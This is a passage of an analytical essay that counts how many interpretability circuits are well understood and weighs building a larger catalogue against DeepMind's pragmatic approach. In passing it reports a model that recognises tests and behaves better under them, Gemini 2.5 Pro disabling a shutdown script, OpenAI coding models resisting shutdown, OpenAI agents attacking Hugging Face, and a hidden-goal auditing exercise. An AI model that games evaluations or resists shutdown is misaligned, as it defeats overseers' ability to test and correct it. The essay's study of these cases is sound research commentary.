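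Even the strict count of five is open to challenge. Nobody has explained how GPT-2 Small's neurons jointly compare two years, or how Haiku works out the line width from earlier lines. Anyone who thinks an account must include those steps would drop greater-than and line breaking, leaving three. Two of those three, copy suppression and succession, each describe a single head, so some people wouldn't call them circuits.

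The range is widest at the fourth standard because studies that replicate a circuit and studies that refute it have often tested different claims. The indirect object circuit is the clearest example. Its main groups of heads reappear in GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia, which supports the algorithm. But the list of heads and connections in GPT-2 Small failed all three of Shi and colleagues' formal tests, and it fails badly on some ordinary sentences. The circuit therefore gets a 4 for the algorithm but a 2 for that list.

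The greater-than circuit failed the same three tests, although Goodfire later found a similar route through the model by another method. HarmlessAI repeated part of the line-breaking analysis in open models but disputes part of the explanation. Tigges and colleagues found successor heads and copy suppression heads in other Pythia models. This confirms that such heads exist, but they didn't test the ten number features or the 77% figure for copy suppression.

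Whether factual recall counts as understood depends, more than for other circuits, on how detailed the account must be. Several groups agree on its broad stages for many kinds of fact, so an account at that level could meet every standard. Identifying the parts involved in recalling a given fact is much harder, since Shone and Dunlap found that changing one fact usually means altering many neurons.

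Induction is the only row that gets a 4 on both readings. Its account made a correct prediction about random tokens, several groups have shown by ablation that induction heads matter, and circuits for repeated sequences transferred in every pair of variants that Rai, Geva and Yao tried. But induction failed one of Shi and colleagues' tests, and larger models may find the earlier token in a different way. If a circuit had to pass every test anyone has tried, none would meet the fourth standard.

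### Why attribution graphs would inflate the count

The table leaves out attribution graphs because each covers only one prompt. A graph followed by a single successful intervention meets the first standard, and anyone with the public tools can make another graph by typing another prompt. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 in Haiku could count as 10,000 separate circuits, one for each ordered pair, though they would mostly reuse the same features.

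Merging all the graphs for one behaviour would solve this only if they clearly showed the same mechanism, but there may be no feature that appears in all of them, as with the "during" prompts. Someone has to work out which graphs share a mechanism and what they have in common, which is much of the work of explaining a circuit.

The Dallas graph is the strongest candidate for its own row, because similar swaps worked for other places and Arora and colleagues found the same steps in another model. Including it would add one to the generous count at every standard but would not change any conclusion about the target of 20.

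### Nanda's list of open problems

Nanda also published a long list of problems for other researchers to work on. The public *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has 38 in its category for circuits in the wild, and records completed work on six of them:

- continuing common sequences
- factual recall
- choosing pronouns
- indirect object identification in a set of models from Stanford
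- backups for the earlier heads in the indirect object circuit
- two-digit addition

For five more, the list gives only the name of someone who said they were working on the problem. A second copy of the list, *Circuits in the wild*, shows 35 of the problems and marks existing work on just two.

These numbers understate what researchers have done. The newest date among the spreadsheet's circuit problems is 1 January 2025, and some older papers are missing too. For the acronym problem, the spreadsheet still lists only a volunteer from July 2023, although García-Carrasco and colleagues published their circuit in 2024. Another problem is whether negative name movers ever help the model, which McDougall and colleagues answered with copy suppression. Two more results are relevant to problems that the spreadsheet leaves blank: Gould and colleagues tested the role of successor heads in numbered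 lists, and McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Including these four problems, at least ten of the 38 have relevant published work.

A problem with recorded work isn't necessarily solved, however. The link for pronouns leads to work whose title describes the circuit as preliminary, and some of the links for addition are about toy models that subtract. Many of the problems also don't require finding a new circuit. Eleven extend the indirect object study, and five more are about things that Nanda found confusing, such as why models have so many induction heads. The list is therefore a poor measure of progress towards 20 circuits.

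### Whether the target of 20 has been met

Nanda wanted at least 20 well-understood circuits, which is closest to the second standard. By that standard the total is between 10 and 16, short of his target. If "in the wild" excludes models built or trained to be easy to study, the docstring and quotation-mark circuits no longer count and the upper figure falls to 14. The total was about two in December 2022, so progress has been substantial.

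The number of circuits meets the target only under the first standard. Even without toy models, the circuits in the table and the four others from automated searches total 20, but nobody has explained several of them.

A fuller search of the literature could change the answer at the second standard, where the generous count needs only four more circuits. It is much less likely to change it at the fourth, where even the generous count would have to nearly triple. Most published circuits have never been tested independently, and where the best-known ones have been, the tests have usually confirmed only part of the original account.

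## Arguments for and against building a larger catalogue

In 2022, Nanda called for at least 20 circuits and gave four reasons for studying more of them in ordinary models. He expected each circuit to reveal principles that apply more widely, and the work on it to improve the methods. Researchers could then check faster methods against the circuits they had already explained. He also thought the work was easy enough for newcomers to the field. The number of explained circuits has since grown from the "maybe three" he counted to between 10 and 16, enough to compare his expectations with what happened.

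### What the first case studies led to

Nanda's examples of general principles came from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The model has backup heads, reuses induction heads to detect a repeated name, and has heads that lower the score of a likely answer. All three findings recurred in other models or tasks. A commenter on Nanda's post mentioned that another researcher had found parts similar to the score-lowering heads in image models, where removing them seemed to make the models overconfident on borderline cases.

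Later work undermined the first explanations of these findings, both the idea that dropout causes backups and the impression that negative heads do harm. The case studies were good at finding phenomena, but researchers needed broader studies to learn how general those phenomena were and what they were for.

A general principle should also make the next circuit easier to explain. The best evidence is an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues used the indirect object circuit to predict how to repair GPT-2 Medium's mistakes on a different task. But knowing about name mover heads helps little with arithmetic, which models compute mostly in MLP neurons.

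The claim that case studies lead to new methods was correct for the years immediately after 2022. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to study their own circuit, other groups used it for the greater-than and Colored Objects tasks, and the first automated searches followed much the same procedure. Transcoders came mainly from attempts to deal with superposition, and less from case studies.

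Researchers used circuits found by hand to check automated methods, but these circuits turned out to be unreliable references. The greater-than circuit probably contains many unnecessary connections, so an automated search can score worse for correctly leaving them out. A few thoroughly tested circuits would be more useful for this purpose than many rough ones.

Nanda estimated that newcomers could run GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in a free online notebook. He advised against starting with much larger models, which he called "a massive pain". Small models were accessible, and free tools now let anyone trace a prompt in some larger ones. However, only about ten of his 38 suggested problems have relevant published work, so accessibility didn't ensure that people would finish the work.

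### Why more circuits might not add up

Nanda also advised people to pick tasks with a simple algorithm, a one-token answer and a natural wrong answer to compare it with. He acknowledged that the field really wanted less cherry-picked problems, but thought people should learn on easy ones first. This is sensible advice for a first project. If most of the field follows it, though, the catalogue will consist mainly of behaviours that were likely to have a short explanation.

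Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since suggested that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the messy rules. If so, researchers could explain 20 more clean circuits and still know little about how much of the model is messy.

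Circuits also interact. Twenty circuits make 190 pairs, and explaining each circuit separately doesn't show what happens when two push towards different answers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but the estimate suggests how far some researchers think the field has to go.

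In a 2025 article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided. They argued that a model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. In their view, researchers should study complex systems from the top down, starting with high-level patterns in a model's activations rather than with neurons and circuits.

A model's size is a good reason to doubt that anyone will understand all of it at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular behaviours have short explanations. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, explained most of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The top-down approach can also leave mechanisms unexplained. A direction in the activations that tracks honesty, for example, could help to detect lies without showing how the model comes to produce them.

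### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from the goal of fully reverse engineering networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. These include prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, neither of which requires examining its internals.

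One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and later found it hard to say what a better score meant. It felt it had learned far more from tests on practical tasks. The team also thought that current models had become better stand-ins for future dangerous ones, and that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon, in which case a programme that needs decades would finish too late to help.

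Its main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

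In another case, DeepMind's researchers worked out, without examining any activations, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

These examples show simple methods producing useful answers quickly. They are weaker evidence that circuits would have added nothing, because the team didn't describe a circuit analysis of either behaviour for comparison. A circuit might also help answer an open question about the Sonnet experiment. If the subtracted direction includes something related to misalignment, removing it might have caused some of the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The team thought this unlikely, but knowing how the model computes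 and uses that direction would be a more direct way to find out.

The case for the kind of catalogue Nanda had wanted is especially weak under the new approach. The team no longer considers GPT-2 Small or toy models generally useful to study, because they are so different from frontier models that researchers can too easily end up studying their quirks. It would still support projects on these models if they had an unusually convincing link to a real problem. Of the five circuits that meet the third standard on the strict count, three come from GPT-2 Small or a toy model.

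The team considered ambitious reverse engineering one bet among many and did not claim that it was useless or should stop. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field should do. The team answered "Maybe?" to the charge that it was giving up, because it had given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making advanced AI safe.

### Replies to the change

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before developing them. He worried that younger safety researchers were settling for small reductions in risk without realising that a deeper understanding of intelligence was possible.

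Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from such small steps, and that many people sincerely believe they can reduce risk substantially. Someone else pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. Hendrycks welcomed the announcement and said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

Ngo's historical examples are less helpful than they seem, because people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded. For every Darwin there may have been hundreds of naturalists whose collections led to nothing, and a catalogue of circuits could also prove useful or lead to nothing. But he does identify a real drawback of the pragmatic approach. The team aims for a promising result within about two weeks and recommends extending an exploratory project only once if researchers have found no way to test its insights.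 The four years of work since 2022 on indirect object identification would have been hard to justify under that rule.

DeepMind's team answers that researchers already find curiosity-driven work more attractive, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably lean away from it. This is a claim about the field's current balance, which the team admitted it found hard to judge.

### Amodei's essay and the optimism of late 2026

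Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for urgency in an April 2025 essay. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and said that Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He expected a model to contain millions of circuits, so researchers would have to automate the search for them. The same month, in a statement reported in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), he called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in that funding round.

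Amodei's argument supports interpretability in general more than it supports a catalogue. A doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without knowing how every cell works, and a scan for AI might detect deception even if nobody knows how the model adds or rhymes. DeepMind's team shares much of his urgency but draws the opposite conclusion about reverse engineering, reasoning that when time is short, researchers should favour methods that already work.

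Optimism about complete explanations returned in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in an essay that most neurons are readable. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI called the day possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning. But according to Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, the most excited people were OpenAI staff who didn't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was merely fine. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch.

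Some supporters were also cautious. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* presents the essay as a possible breakthrough but says Cammarata could be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. It notes that Chris Olah, a founder of the field, once suggested that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If Cammarata is right, labelling the parts of a circuit will take much less work, but there will be just as many circuits, and researchers will still need to explain how their parts work together.

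### How much work a complete catalogue would take

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Nobody knows how many mechanisms a frontier model has, or even whether its behaviour divides neatly into mechanisms that people could count. The following numbers are therefore assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear:

- A model has $N$ = 1,000,000 mechanisms, which is at the low end of Amodei's "millions".
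- Explaining and testing one takes $c$ = 125 working days, or half a researcher-year of 250 days.

The total is then

$$N c = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 125 \text{ days} = 500{,}000 \text{ researcher-years}.$$

A thousand researchers would need 500 years, and 20 explained circuits would cover 0.002% of the mechanisms.

Suppose AI agents do a share $a$ of the work on each mechanism. The human work falls to $Nc(1-a)$, which is 50,000 researcher-years if $a$ is 90% and 5,000 if it is 99%. In the 99% case, a thousand researchers could finish in five years. Computing for the agents would also cost $1 billion for a million mechanisms, assuming $1,000 per mechanism.

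Mechanisms may also share parts. Let $K$ be the number of shared parts, $p$ the time needed to explain one, and $r$ the time needed to work out how the parts combine in a particular mechanism. The total becomes

$$K p + N r.$$

If there is one shared part for every 100 mechanisms, and each part takes 125 days to explain and each combination 25 days, sharing reduces the work by almost four fifths. The table also applies these assumptions to a model with only 10,000 mechanisms.

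| Who does the work | Researcher-years, 10,000 mechanisms | Researcher-years, 1,000,000 mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Agents do 90% | 500 | 50,000 |
| Agents do 99% | 50 | 5,000 |
| People, with shared parts | 1,050 | 105,000 |
| Agents do 99%, with shared parts | 10.5 | 1,050 |

Sharing parts between mechanisms saves less work than one might expect because someone still has to explain each combination. For a million mechanisms with shared parts, about 95% of the work goes into explaining the combinations and 5% into explaining the parts. The assumed saving is also optimistic, since it is close to the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks they expected to be similar.

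The figure for agents depends on how much checking people have to do. If agents do 99% of the work, a person still has to spend just over one day on each mechanism. If properly checking an agent's account takes five days, a million mechanisms would take at least 20,000 researcher-years, however fast the agents are.

There is some evidence that checking would take time. Outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That analysis didn't involve circuits, but an overconfident account of a circuit would cause similar problems. However,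 a program can run many of the tests on circuits, such as ablations on new prompts, without relying on an agent's judgement.

Interactions between mechanisms could raise the total again, because a million mechanisms make about 500 billion pairs. If only one pair in a million needed its own study, at the same 125 days, this would add 500,000 studies and increase the work done by people alone by half. Developers also replace their models often, so a catalogue that takes five years to build would be useful only if much of it carried over to later models.

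A partial catalogue might still cover a lot of ordinary behaviour, because models presumably use some mechanisms far more than others. Assume that use follows Zipf's law, a pattern found in word frequencies, so that the $k$th most common mechanism is used $1/k$ times as often as the most common. The share of all use covered by the top $n$ is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N}.$$

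With a million mechanisms, the top 20 would account for 25% of all use and the top 1,000 for 52%. This makes the job look much more hopeful. But researchers have mostly picked circuits because they were easy to study, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as sabotage, are likely to be rare.

Under these assumptions, making a complete catalogue by hand is not feasible. Making one mostly with agents could be feasible if the number of mechanisms is closer to ten thousand than a million, or if each mechanism can be checked very quickly. Estimating the number of mechanisms and the time needed to check each one would be more informative than adding a few more circuits of the usual kind.

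### What each side would need in order to proceed

People who want a larger catalogue would first need to agree on what belongs in it. The indirect object circuit can pass or fail a test depending on the type of ablation, the prompts, and whether the claim is about particular heads or the general algorithm. Researchers could state these choices before they run the final tests, and report the worst results as well as the average.

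The pragmatic approach also needs standards, since a method can do well on a stand-in task but fail on the real problem. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. One commenter on the team's announcement, citing the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, argued that a field matures when its members agree which problems are urgent and one approach solves them better than its rivals. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on which problems are urgent.

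Next, researchers would have to choose tasks without regard to how easy they look. They could pick words at random from ordinary text, try to explain how a model predicted each one, and publish the failures too. Even a small sample would be informative. If they explained 15 out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share they could explain would run from about 51% to 91%. They couldn't estimate that share from twenty successes on hand-picked tasks. Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter is a start, but they judged it informally, on prompts they had chosen themselves.

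Both sides also need access to the weights of frontier models. DeepMind's team learned that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the instruction that had worked on Gemini. The team could not investigate why because those models are closed. Outside researchers can study large open models, but these may behave differently from the closed models that people are most worried about.

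OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced one way to provide such access. Four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would assess the company's models from the inside. They would get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and training data, according to the passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

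Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports OpenAI's statement that the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's phrase "deep access" is vague.

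This is more access to closed models than most outside interpretability researchers have had, and it could show whether explanations of neurons help with problems a developer faces. It does much less for a shared catalogue, because other groups cannot repeat Goodfire's experiments unless OpenAI gives them access too. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

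The most direct way to compare the two approaches would be to test their predictions. One team could study a model's circuits while another, with the same budget, used only prompting, simple classifiers and the model's written reasoning. Both would then predict how the model behaves on unusual prompts that neither team had seen, including some on which it fails. If knowing the circuits led to better predictions, that would be a strong argument for explaining more of them, even if that took a lot of work. If it didn't, supporters of a catalogue would have to argue that the catalogue will become useful only once it covers much more of the model.

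Researchers have already run a similar test, cited by DeepMind's team, in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other groups tried to discover it. But the investigators had access to a dataset that contained some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could reveal much of the answer. A fair test of circuits would need a problem that nobody could solve just by searching the data.
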